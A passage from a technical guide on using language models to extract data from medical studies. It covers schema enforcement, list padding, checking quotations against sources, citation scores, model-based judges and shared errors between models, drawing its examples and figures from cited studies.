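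A schema can require a field but allow it to be empty. *ExtractBench*, the benchmark that scores omissions and hallucinations separately, also distinguishes a field that the model explicitly left empty from one that is absent from its output. If the bleeding field is required but can be empty, an empty field means that the model found nothing to report, while an absent field suggests that the model skipped it.

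### Enforcing the form of an answer

A reviewer can put the schema in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or use software that enforces it. Enforcement, known as constrained decoding, works on the token probabilities. Before the model writes each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero. It then scales up the others so that they add up to 1 again:

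```
new probability = old probability / total probability of all allowed tokens
```

According to *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a benchmark of such software, commercial providers such as OpenAI have built schema support into their services. The schemas usually describe JSON, a text format of named fields and their values.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcing a schema can't reduce the chance of a correct answer if the schema allows that answer and the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. Enforcement divides each allowed token's probability by the total probability of all allowed tokens, which is at most 1, so an allowed answer never becomes less likely. But if the schema excludes the correct answer, the chance of getting that answer falls to zero.

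In the earlier illustration of the bleeding field, the model gave "0" a probability of 50%, "not reported" 20% and other numbers 30%. If the field accepts only whole numbers, the software removes "not reported", which is the correct entry, and the probability of 0 rises to 50/80, or 62.5%. If the field can also be empty, the model may still enter 0, but it can abstain.

Some prompts tell the model to enter a value even when it can't find one. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting structured data from images, includes a prompt that does this for required fields with a closed list of values. If the model can't find the answer, it is told to use the schema's default value or, if there is none, the first value on the list. If a field for bleeding severity had no default and its list began with "none", a model following the prompt would fabricate the entry "none" for a trial that never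 mentioned bleeding.

Enforcing a form doesn't make models use the option to abstain. In the study of invented reactions to social-media posts, Usman also enforced a form that accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty field. Five small open-weight models filled it in 40 times each and never abstained on the mood of the replies, their themes or the representative quotation. Two of them used "insufficient evidence" 12 times in total, but only for how controversial the post was. Enforcement would also prevent a model from refusing in prose, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did instead of inventing reactions to fill in the required form.

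### Lists with a minimum length

A schema can also cause errors by requiring a minimum number of entries in a list. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, tested eight open-weight models on 558 documents, including emails, job advertisements and medical case reports. They asked for items such as requests or medications and set a minimum of three or five. The table covers documents that contained fewer items than the minimum:

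| Instruction | Lists with too many entries |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% |
| Minimum stated in the prompt | 55.4% |
| Minimum enforced by software | 90.1% |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% |

Most of the extra entries were real text from the document that didn't answer the question, such as an email's sign-off returned in a list of requests. When a document contained no items of the right kind, the models returned at least one entry 34.9% of the time with no minimum and 82.4% with an enforced minimum of even one. A schema that requires at least one adverse event from every trial would carry the same risk.

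Automatic retries made the problem worse. Many programs send output that breaks the schema back to the model with an error message. When Barali and Paudel did this with lists that were too short, the share of lists with too many entries rose from 10% to 69% for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Telling the models to list all the available items if there were fewer than the minimum removed the padding effect on average, but the share of true items they missed rose to 24.3%, compared with 17.0% with no minimum. The study didn't test closed models such as GPT or Claude, or lists whose entries have several fields.

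### Valid form, wrong value

Models now follow schemas much more reliably than they extract the right values. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models, several of which now have successors. GPT-5.4, the best overall, satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values exactly matched the reference standard. On text converted from PDFs, the best model got 67.2% of the values right. Some of the gap reflects strict scoring, which counted "United States" as wrong where the reference had "American", and counted the right items as wrong if they were in the wrong order.

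Enforcement can also change what a model writes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, asked three small models to edit 70 hospital admission notes without changing any clinical facts. When the schema was only in the prompt, one of them, Mistral-7B, produced valid output on the first attempt for 74–79% of notes. With enforcement, all three models produced valid output every time. Yet the edited notes kept a median of only 33%, 43% or 70% of the original numbers, depending on the model. For Llama 3, enforcement itself reduced the share of numbers kept and made the notes shorter.

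Some of these losses may be harmless, because the counting program ignored numbers attached to letters, so changing "5 mg" to "5mg" would count as a lost number. The task was editing, not extraction, but checking only the output's form would have missed any real losses.

### A schema for 734 articles on anticoagulants

Mortezaagha and colleagues used a detailed schema to extract data from 734 PDFs on measuring levels of direct oral anticoagulants, a group of blood-thinning drugs that includes apixaban and dabigatran. Their software divided the 7,228 pages into chunks of up to eight pages and separated out 824 captions. An OCR model from the company Mistral processed each chunk and caption five times, once for each group of fields:

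| Group | Examples of fields |
|---|---|
| Article and design | Journal, year, type of study |
| Patients and reasons for testing | Drugs measured, number of patients, subgroups such as kidney disease |
| Laboratory methods | Type of test, handling of the blood sample |
| Timing, thresholds and outcomes | Time since the last dose, drug-level thresholds, bleeding, length of follow-up |
| Performance of substitute tests | Sensitivity, specificity, correlation with the drug level |

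The schema included instructions not to infer or guess, to ignore the reference list, and to leave a field empty if the article was unclear or didn't contain the information. It also set priorities between categories. For example, the model had to classify a study of a test's accuracy as a diagnostic accuracy study rather than a general cohort study. For the main classifications, the model had to quote the sentence or paragraph that justified its choice.

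### Merging the chunks into one record

The software then merged the answers from all the chunks of an article. For a single-value field, such as the year, all non-empty answers had to be identical, and the software flagged any conflict for a person to resolve. This rule is sensible because picking one automatically would hide the disagreement.

A lack of conflicts is weak evidence that a value is correct. The paper reports that conflicts were infrequent but gives no number. It reports 978 page chunks for the 734 articles, so at least about two-thirds of the articles had only one chunk. In those articles, only a caption could contradict the value. Even in longer articles, the relevant information is often in only one chunk, so a wrong answer has nothing to conflict with.

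For fields with several values, the software combined the lists and removed duplicates, which can destroy the links between values. Suppose an article reports that surgeons operated once a patient's apixaban level was below 30 ng/mL or dabigatran level was below 50 ng/mL. The merged record would contain:

```
Drugs:       apixaban, dabigatran
Thresholds:  30 ng/mL, 50 ng/mL
```

These lists allow four pairings of drug and threshold, but only two are true. The order of the lists doesn't show which pairings are true, because the software sorts each list by first appearance. If the article also used 30 ng/mL for rivaroxaban, removing the duplicate threshold would leave three drugs and two thresholds.

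The link between a drug and its threshold can be lost even if the article fits into one chunk, because the schema puts drugs and thresholds in different groups and the model extracts each group separately. The link is kept if the model happens to include the drug's name in the threshold entry. Otherwise a reviewer has to recover it from the quoted sentences, which the software also pools into a list.

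Mortezaagha and colleagues also paired every drug listed for an article with every coagulation test listed for it. The counts of these pairs can show how many articles on apixaban also reported a certain test, but not whether the researchers used that test on patients taking apixaban, since the same article may have covered other drugs.

A better schema would store each threshold as a complete entry:

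```
Drug: apixaban     Threshold: below 30 ng/mL   Use: surgery can go ahead
Drug: dabigatran   Threshold: below 50 ng/mL   Use: surgery can go ahead
```

Each entry would also have its own evidence field. The software could then merge whole entries without separating a drug from its threshold. An entry would still be incomplete if the drug's name and the threshold were in different chunks. Giving the model the whole article avoids this, if the model can handle the length.

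### How far to trust the results

The model filled in over 99% of eligible evidence fields, meaning those where the information was present and the system could extract it from the OCR output. Most of the missing evidence was in dense tables or complex figures, so quotations may be missing most often for the results that reviewers most need to check.

The model writes the quotation in the evidence field itself, so the quotation may not occur in the article. The paper describes automatic checks for corrupted characters, implausible numbers and wrong data types, but apparently none for this. *StructSense* (Chhetri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes such a check when merging chunks, and discards an extracted term if either the term or the sentence recorded as its source is missing from the source text.

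Mortezaagha and colleagues also had experts judge whether the extracted values were correct, based on a random sample of 50 studies. These are some of the scores before and after they refined the schema and the prompt:

| Fields | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome definitions and length of follow-up | 33% | 95% |
| Presence and type of clinical outcomes | 50% | 100% |
| Patient subgroups | 63% | 95% |
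| Time of measurement relative to the dose | 70% | 90% |
| Study design | 75% | 100% |
| Numeric thresholds | 100% | 100% |

The extraction that produced the low scores in the "before" column also used a schema, so restricting the answers was not enough. The refinements included clearer definitions, a "None/NA" option for articles that measured no outcomes, and rules for separating what a study examined from what it mentioned as background.

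The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. In the paper, an expert reviewed a random sample of 50 articles, recorded the recurring errors and helped revise the schema to address them. The paper doesn't mention a second sample, so the later scores appear to come from the same articles. If so, they show that the revisions fixed known errors, and the system could do worse on the other 684 articles. A new sample from those would have been a fairer test.

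The reviewers also saw the model's answers and quotations while judging them, which makes it easier to accept a plausible answer than to find one independently. The version of the article shown alongside them was reconstructed from the OCR output, so it could contain the same errors as the extracted values.

The scoring may also have missed fabricated values. A field that the article did not report counted as ineligible, not incorrect. If this rule was applied literally, a threshold invented for an article that reported none would not have lowered the score. The 100% score for numeric thresholds also does not show whether each threshold was matched to the right drug, because the reviewers only had to confirm the values, units and supporting evidence.

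Scores of 33%, 63%, 75% and 95% are impossible with the stated sample of 50 studies, because each study counts for 2 percentage points. The confidence intervals printed beside them match 16, 32, 38 and 48 studies out of 50, or 32%, 64%, 76% and 96%. According to a note, the percentages are shares of eligible fields, so the real denominators may not have been 50. If they weren't, the intervals are wrong. For example, the interval printed for 95% is 86.5% to 98.9%, but if that score meant 19 correct out of 20, it would be about 76% to 99%.

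The paper credits the schema with reducing unsupported inference, but it includes no test of the system without one. Its "ablation-style" evaluation compares an earlier schema with a later one, and the paper leaves a comparison with unconstrained extraction to future work.

### Comparing constrained and free output

Schmidt and Cimiano (2025), in *Grammar-constrained decoding for structured information extraction with fine-tuned generative models*, trained small models to fill in nested records of patients, treatments and outcomes from clinical trial abstracts. They then tested the models with and without the grammar constraint. With the constraint, the best model's F1 rose from 0.062 to 0.413 on diabetes trials and from 0.045 to 0.47 on glaucoma trials.

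Much of this gain probably came from making the output parseable, because one misplaced marker can make a whole nested record unusable. Schmidt and Cimiano also chose the training settings that worked best with enforcement, which biased the comparison in its favour. The test sets had only 20 and 21 abstracts, and the models were tiny by current standards, at about 0.2 billion parameters.

Even with enforcement, many values were wrong or missing. On the glaucoma trials, F1 was 0.65 for the dose, 0.38 for the number of patients in a group and 0.11 for the standard error of a change. Adding a mechanism to help the models copy words from the abstract lowered the overall scores.

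Evidence on larger models comes mostly from other tasks, and the results conflict:

- Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models on maths, science and logic problems. Asking for a structured format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it cost another 1.6. Three newer closed models lost little or nothing when asked for a format without enforcement.
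- *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Asking for JSON changed accuracy only slightly, but enforcing it cost between 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B.
- Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcement matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and format stayed the same. The most consistent gains came from limits on the answer itself, such as requiring exactly four letters in a puzzle whose answer always has four.

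Their proof assumes that the model's reasoning stays the same, so it doesn't rule out the losses in the other two studies. If a model has to reason inside the form, enforcement can change the reasoning too. Limits on the answer also need care in data extraction, because a schema that caps the daily dose at 20 mg would block many typing errors but also block the correct entry for a trial that used 40 mg.

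Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format. A reviewer could likewise ask the model for the relevant passages and values in prose before it fills in the table. A number can change or disappear during the conversion, so the reviewer should still compare the final table with the article.

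## Testing whether a quoted sentence exists and supports the value

A schema can require a quotation for every value, but the model can still quote a sentence that doesn't exist or that proves nothing about the value. Two tests address this. A verbatim check is a program's search for the quotation in the source text, and a support check asks whether the quotation is enough to establish the value. A simple search for the value itself fits between them:

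```
1. Find the quotation in the cited page or section.
   a. Search for it character for character.
   b. If that fails, remove differences of formatting and search again.
   c. If that fails and the quotation contains an ellipsis,
      search for its parts in order.
   Not found: reject the quotation.
2. Look for the value in the source text that matched.
   Missing, but computed: look for each of its inputs.
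   Otherwise missing: send the value to a person.
3. Write the field and its value as a full statement.
   Ask whether the matched text establishes every part of it.
   Anything but a clear yes: send the value to a person.
```

### Finding the quotation

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well models back up clinical answers with quotations, uses this kind of three-stage search. An exact search fails on trivial differences such as a curly quotation mark or an extra space, so the program converts both texts to lower case, unifies quotation marks and dashes, collapses spaces, and removes reference markers and table markup. How much this matters depends on the model. For Claude Opus 5, 99.5% of quotations matched exactly and the other 0.5% matched after this clean-up. For Claude Haiku 4.5, only 44.8% matched exactly, and the clean-up added another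 23.9%.

Ellipses are riskier. The program ignores any part of the quotation shorter than ten characters, and requires at least two longer parts to occur in the section in the right order. Suppose the article on the invented blood-pressure trial has this sentence: "At 12 weeks, the mean change in systolic pressure was −8.0 mmHg (SE 1.2) in the drug group and −5.0 mmHg (SE 1.2) in the control group." Both of these misleading quotations would pass:

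- "in the drug group … −5.0 mmHg (SE 1.2)". Both parts are genuine and in order, but together they make −5.0 look like the drug group's result.
- "the mean change in systolic pressure was … −9.0 mmHg … in the drug group". The article contains no −9.0, but "−9.0 mmHg" has only nine characters, so the program ignores it.

Few quotations in the study relied on this rule (7.3% for one older model and 0.1% or less for most models). For data extraction, banning ellipses and having the model give two separate quotations would still be safer.

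Some programs accept approximate matches, which can let a wrong number through. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that judges whether research papers are original, scores each quotation from 0 to 1 and accepts anything above 0.6. If the matching words are close together, the score is 0.7 times the average share of words matched in the pieces of the quotation that match well enough, plus 0.3 times the share of pieces that do. The quoted sentence has 18 words up to "drug group". If the program treats them as one piece and one word is wrong, such as the number or "control" in place of "drug", the score is 0.7 × 17/18 + 0.3, or about 0.96, and the quotation is accepted.

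A check based on similar meaning can also reject good evidence. *Evidotes* (2026) describes a system that finds research evidence relevant to people's health posts. Of its 621 quotations, 480 matched the source directly and another 121 were close paraphrases. The check flagged the remaining 20 as invalid, but a doctor judged that 11 of them had been derived correctly from their sources. A paraphrase may be good enough for a health question, but a reviewer checking a dose needs the article's exact words.

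A quotation can also match the converted text exactly and still contain a conversion error. Zhang and colleagues, for example, checked quotations from tables and figures against GPT-4o transcriptions rather than the published pages.

### Finding the value in the quotation

The search for the value has to match complete numbers, or it will find "1.2" inside "11.2" and "5 mg" inside "25 mg". It should also treat "two" as 2. It should run on the matched source text rather than the model's version of the quotation, where it would find the invented −9.0.

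A value that is missing from the source isn't always an error, because it may have been computed, like the daily dose of 10 mg. Ahuja and colleagues' EviSearch system highlights the part of the page that supports each value. For 73% of numeric values, the highlighted region contained every number in the value, and for another 9% it contained some of them. The remaining values weren't printed on the cited page. A program that deleted every value it couldn't find would therefore delete many correct ones. Instead, it should look for the inputs of computed values and send any other values it can't find to a person.

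### Judging whether the quotation is enough

The usual standard for support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A source supports a statement if an ordinary reader would agree that, "according to the source", the statement is true. The statement must first make sense on its own, so in the paper's example, "he was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The standard allows simple reasoning, such as working out an age from two dates.

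A table cell needs the same treatment. The entry −8.0 becomes "At week 12, the mean change in systolic pressure among everyone analysed in the drug group was −8.0 mmHg". The quotation has to support every part of that statement. These are the results for several entries from the invented trial:

| Entry | Quotation | Quotation found? | Value in it? | Enough to establish the entry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
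| −8.0, change in the drug group | The full sentence above | Yes | Yes | Almost: it doesn't identify who was analysed |
| −5.0, change in the drug group | The full sentence above | Yes | Yes | No: −5.0 is the control result |
| 1.2, standard deviation | "−8.0 mmHg (SE 1.2) in the drug group" | Yes | Yes | No: 1.2 is a standard error |
| 1.2, standard deviation | "−8.0 (1.2)", from a table | Yes | Yes | Impossible to tell |
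| 10 mg, daily dose | "each tablet contained 5 mg of the drug" and "one tablet every morning and evening" | Yes | No, but both inputs are | Yes, if the dose stayed the same |
| 0, bleeds in the drug group | "No patient had a bleed" | No | Not tested | Not tested |

A program can catch the invented quotation about bleeds without any judgement, but it can't catch the standard error entered as a standard deviation, because the number 1.2 is in both the article and the quotation. The support check can show that the entry is wrong only if the quotation includes the label "SE" or "standard error", which in a table is often in a heading or footnote. Without the label, a lenient judge will accept 1.2 as a standard deviation. A strict judge will find the evidence insufficient, but would also do so if someone had correctly entered 1.2 as a standard error. The schema should therefore include the heading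 or footnote as well as the cell.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Two scores summarise support checks over a whole document or table. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their statement. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined both scores using the "according to" test. Human judges applied them to four search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human judges with a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another.

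Suppose an evidence table contains four values from the invented trial:

| Value | Sentences cited | Do they fully support it together? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg per tablet | Tablet strength | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 10 mg per day | Tablet strength; number of tablets | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Standard deviation 1.2 | Result with "SE 1.2" | No | 0 of 1 |
| 0 bleeds | None | No | None given |

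Citation recall is 2/4, or 50%, and citation precision is 3/4, or 75%. Both sentences about the dose count because they support the value together, although neither is enough alone.

Studies treat partial support differently. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a study of citations in medical answers, counts a citation as precise if it supports any part of the statement. The sentence with "SE 1.2" gives the right group, outcome and week, so it could count under that rule and raise precision to 100%. Wang, Tan and colleagues chose the rule because partial support is common in medicine, and one study they cite found it for 62.4% of claims. In extraction, though, accepting a sentence that supports everything except the statistic can let a wrong value through.

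Citation recall also does not count omitted values, unlike the recall used to score extraction. A table with one well-supported value and 99 wrongly empty fields has a citation recall of 100%.

### Fourteen models and four clinical guidelines

Zhang and colleagues tested the steps separately for 14 models from six companies. They used four American guidelines, which covered heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They chose 74 subsections and had GPT-4o-mini write three questions about each, for a total of 222 synthetic questions. In each set of three, one question asked directly for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the options with a patient. Every model received the same guideline sections for a given question, so differences in searching couldn't affect the comparison. Each model had to answer in two or three sentences and put a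 short quotation after each claim.

A program separated the answers into sentences, and a model picked out those that made a clinical claim. The program then checked whether each claim had a quotation that occurred in the cited section. Finally, DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether the quotations fully supported the claim, partly supported it, didn't support it or contradicted it. The table gives results for some of the models as percentages of all their claims:

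| Model | Claims | With a verbatim quotation | Fully supported by the quotations | Fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 568 | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
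| GPT-4.1-mini | 570 | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The two small models at the bottom often failed to give any verbatim quotation, whereas Opus 5 gave at least one for 645 of its 658 claims (98.0%). However, its quotations fully supported only 244 claims (37.1% of the 658). They partly supported 399, gave no support to two and contradicted none. A verbatim check alone would have given Opus 5 nearly the same score as GPT-5-mini, whose quotations fully supported a share of its claims more than twice as large.

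Most of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that Opus 5 had received. For 345 claims, the quotations supported only part of the claim. DeepSeek V4 Flash searched the same sections for text covering the rest, and a program checked that this text was verbatim. The search succeeded for 316 claims, which, added to the 244, gives 560 of 658, or 85.1%. So Opus 5 mostly didn't invent facts, but a reader couldn't have known that from its quotations alone. The paper reports no human check of this search, so the 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1%.

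The 37.1% is also the lowest of three runs; the other two scored 43.4% and 43.2%. GPT-5-mini scored between 78.3% and 81.8%, so the gap between the two models is much larger than the variation between runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

### Why partial support is so common

A claim is only partly supported if even one of its details is missing from the quotation. For example, Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation included the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. Of the 401 claims by Opus 5 that had a verbatim quotation but were not fully supported, 347 added details like this. Another 40 were firmer than the quotation, for example by replacing "may consider" with "should". Most of the rest widened the group of patients or presented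 an association as a cause.

Long claims contain more details and are harder to support. More than half of Opus 5's quoted claims had at least 35 words, and its quotations fully supported only 28.1% of those, compared with 59.3% of claims under 25 words. But length explains little of the difference between models. Among quoted claims, GPT-5.4 scored 76.9% and Opus 5 scored 37.8%. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5.4 and kept its own success rate at each length, it would have scored about 45%.

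The instructions mattered more. The original prompt asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage". When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supports "EVERY point the claim makes", the share of claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Opus 5 and from 78.3% to 88.6% for GPT-5-mini. The quotations became 1.27 times as long on average, which seems like little extra reading for a reviewer. But GPT-4.1-mini gave verbatim quotations for fewer claims under the new wording, and its overall score fell to 8.3%.

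### How reliable the model judge was

Two of the researchers independently judged 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing the verdicts of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model had judged 30 of the pairs fully supported, 30 partly supported and ten unsupported or contradicted. The two researchers agreed with each other on 91.4% of pairs. The model agreed with one of them on 91.4% and with the other on 88.6%.

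In nearly all the disagreements, the judge model was stricter than the two people. Both people accepted all 30 pairs that it had judged fully supported, but of the 30 it had judged partly supported, one person considered four fully supported and the other considered five. The judge was therefore slightly too strict, as intended, since it was instructed to give less credit when two verdicts seemed possible. If the same share of the 399 partly supported claims by Opus 5 deserved full marks, its score would rise from 37.1% to about 45–47%. This correction is rough because it rests on 30 pairs. The absence of wrong acceptances is encouraging, but with only 30 pairs the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

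Other judges gave different scores. The table shows the share of claims with a verbatim quotation that each judge considered fully supported:

| Judge | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.8% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.9% | 77.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.6% | 65.9% |

All three judges found the same large gap between the models, and GPT-5-mini didn't favour its own answers. But scores from different judges can't be compared, since changing the judge moved GPT-5-mini's result by up to 13 points.

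### Why table cells may give different results

A table cell holds one value, so it has no room for an extra fact such as the starting week for aspirin. Unsupported additions should therefore be rarer in data extraction than in answers to clinical questions.

The field definition, however, adds six details that the cell doesn't show, such as the group and the time point. A sentence in a trial report may omit several of these because a heading or the previous paragraph gives them. If a quotation had an independent 90% chance of covering each detail, it would cover all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

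The judge's instructions would also have to change, because a quotation for a table cell has to show that the value matches the field definition. Zhang and colleagues let the judge take background from the question, so if a question was about a patient with diabetes, the quotation didn't have to mention diabetes. A judge that treated a field definition the same way would assume "drug group, week 12" and accept "pressure fell by 6.1 mmHg" as support for −6.1, although that is the week 6 result.

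There is little direct evidence on table cells. In EviSearch, a checker reads the cited page and fills in the field itself before comparing its answer with the extracted value. It reproduced 98.9% of the values in the table. But it saw the whole page, so this figure doesn't show how often the stored quotation would have been enough for a reader to confirm the value. Reproducing a value doesn't prove it correct either, because the same model did the extraction and the checking and could misread the same column both times.

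### Web sources and the SourceCheckup audit

Checking support is even more important when a model chooses its own sources. SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to judge whether the web pages cited in a model's answer to a medical question support the statements in that answer. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the results, half or more of the responses were not fully supported. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, notes that valid links did not ensure full support, even for models that searched for sources before answering.

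Support rates look worse when measured per response than per statement, because one unsupported statement keeps the whole response from counting as fully supported. If each statement independently had a 90% chance of being supported, only 59% of five-statement responses would be fully supported. A reviewer who wants to know how many table cells to distrust needs the rate per statement.

In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) give a starker example of real sources that don't support the claims they are cited for. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 medical questions and told them to cite articles by PubMed number, the identifier in the main database of medical literature. Every number belonged to a real article, but the cited article did not even partly support the claim in 96.3% of cases for GPT-4o and 85.7% for GPT-5. These models were citing from memory, whereas an extraction model is given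 the article, so its rate of unsupported citations should be far lower.

### Med-V1, a small model for checking support

Checking every value with a leading model can be expensive. The two Med-V1 models have only three billion parameters each, so they can check many claims cheaply. Each takes a claim with the title and abstract of an article, explains its reasoning and gives a score from −2 (the article clearly refutes the claim) to +2 (it clearly supports it). Jin and colleagues trained them on 1.5 million synthetic examples, each scored by three larger models. They kept an example only if at least two of the larger models gave the same score and the third was within one point.

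On five collections of biomedical claims, the two versions chose correctly between "support", "contradict" and "not enough information" an average of 72.8% and 73.2% of the time. The untrained versions scored about 51%, and much larger models, including GPT-5, scored between 71.7% and 73.6%.

The error rate is about 27%, but many of these errors come from the benchmark. Two people reviewed 100 mistakes by each version. In 68 of one version's mistakes and 71 of the other's, the claim was badly written or the model's answer was also acceptable. If these samples were typical, the real error rate would be roughly 8–9%. That is probably too low, because nobody reviewed the cases in which the model agreed with a wrong label. People also found the task hard. When three trained annotators scored 100 training examples, each matched the verdict they later agreed on in only 73 to 78 cases, even after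 Jin and colleagues merged the five scores into negative, neutral and positive.

Med-V1 has two drawbacks for checking extracted values. It was trained and tested on titles and abstracts, while values in an evidence table often come from the full text. Its accuracy figures also count partial support as support, so they don't show whether the model can distinguish a quotation that supports every detail from one that leaves out the time point. Most of the failures in the guideline study involved this distinction.

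Jin and colleagues also used Med-V1 to look for wrong citations in 6,152 clinical guidelines. It flagged about 5% of some 57,000 cited statements as contradicting their source. Two people checked 100 of the flagged statements and confirmed 32. In one confirmed case, a guideline stated that exercise before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial had found no lasting benefit. The other 68 included model errors, unclear claims and cases where the abstract had too little information to decide.

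### What to do when a checker rejects a value

The available error rates come from different tasks and aren't directly comparable:

| Checker | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' model (2023) | Agreement with people | 85.1% for citation recall, 77.6% for precision |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Agreement with two people on 70 pairs | 91.4% and 88.6% |
| Med-V1 | Accuracy on five benchmarks | 72.8% and 73.2% |
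| Med-V1 | Contradictions confirmed by people | 32 of 100 |
| EviSearch's checker | Rejected values that were in fact correct | 53% |

The last figure comes from an experiment in which Ahuja and colleagues let the checker remove values. More than half of the values it removed were correct. A checker that finds no evidence for a value can't distinguish missing evidence from evidence it overlooked.

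False alarms are common even with a good checker, because most extracted values are correct. Suppose a table has 1,000 values, 50 of them wrong, and a checker classifies 90% of both the correct and the wrong values correctly. It flags 45 wrong values and 95 correct ones, so only 32% of the flagged values are wrong. Deleting all 140 would remove about twice as many correct values as wrong ones. If a person reviews them instead, that person rereads 14% of the table to find 90% of the errors, and the other five wrong values stay in the table marked as supported.

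## Second readings and disagreement between models as a guide to review

A reviewer can also choose which values to reread by having the whole table extracted twice, with two models or by two routes, and comparing the results. The reviewer provisionally accepts the values on which the two readings agree and checks the rest against the article. In the invented blood-pressure trial, one reading might find −8.0 for week 12 while the other takes −6.1 from the week 6 column. The mismatch shows that at least one reading is wrong before anyone knows the right answer. Double extraction by two people works the same way.

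The method depends on the two readings not making the same mistakes. If both enter −6.1, the wrong value goes into the table with a mark of agreement beside it. Suppose a table has 1,000 fields and each reading gets 100 of them wrong. The result depends on how many errors they share (assuming that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong value):

| Fields both get wrong | Fields sent to a person | Fields accepted | Wrong values accepted |
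|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 820 | 10 (1.2%) |
| 50 | 100 | 900 | 50 (5.6%) |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |

If the errors were independent, the readings would share about ten errors (10% of 10%). In the bottom row, the readings agree on every field, so comparing them reveals no errors. High agreement between two models can therefore mean that both are accurate or that both make the same errors.

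### How often models share their errors

Different models make the same errors far more often than chance would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, versus 33% for random choices. In another set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

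Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Using models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee two independent readings. These models are old, and two models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer by chance when there are only three wrong options. A trial report contains many more wrong numbers, but only a few of them are plausible for a given field.

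Asking more models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote didn't always select the correct answer.

Data extraction shows the same problem. When Vivekanantha and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro the same 384 fields on knee surgery, GPT-5.2 got 25 completely wrong and Gemini got 21. Independent errors would have overlapped in one or two fields, but both models were wrong in 15. The paper doesn't report how often they gave the same wrong answer. Its headline result is that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1%), but the counts in its table add up to only 339 (88%). By those counts, neither answer is fully correct in the other 12% of fields,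 so a reviewer can't get a fully correct value there by choosing between the two.

A quotation doesn't protect against a shared error either. Young, Fonseca and Poston (2026), in *From API to Action*, had four older models extract details of 67 brain-stimulation trials from registry records. One trial combined stimulation through the scalp with deep brain stimulation, which requires surgery to implant electrodes. All four models classified the trial as non-invasive, even though they each quoted the sentence that named the deep brain stimulation group.

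Some shared errors have causes outside the models, such as a table that lost its headings in PDF conversion or a vaguely defined field. A second reading is more useful if it avoids some of these causes, for example by working from the page image when the first worked from the text. A vague field definition will affect every reading until someone rewrites it.

### Two models in a living review

The best-known test of this method in medicine is *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* (2025) by Khan, Ayub and colleagues. A living review is one that its team keeps updating as new trials appear. Theirs covered first treatments for a type of metastatic prostate cancer. They asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both now long out of date, to extract 23 items from each of 22 publications from ten trials. They used five of the publications to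 develop the prompts and the other 17 to test them.

Where the two models disagreed, each received the other's answer and checked it against the source. These are the results for the 17 test publications (where there are two figures, the first is for GPT-4 Turbo and the second for Claude 3 Opus):

| Fields | Number | Accuracy | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 391 | 89%, 90% | 2.3%, 2.8% |
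| Models agreed at once | 342 | 94% | 0.25% |
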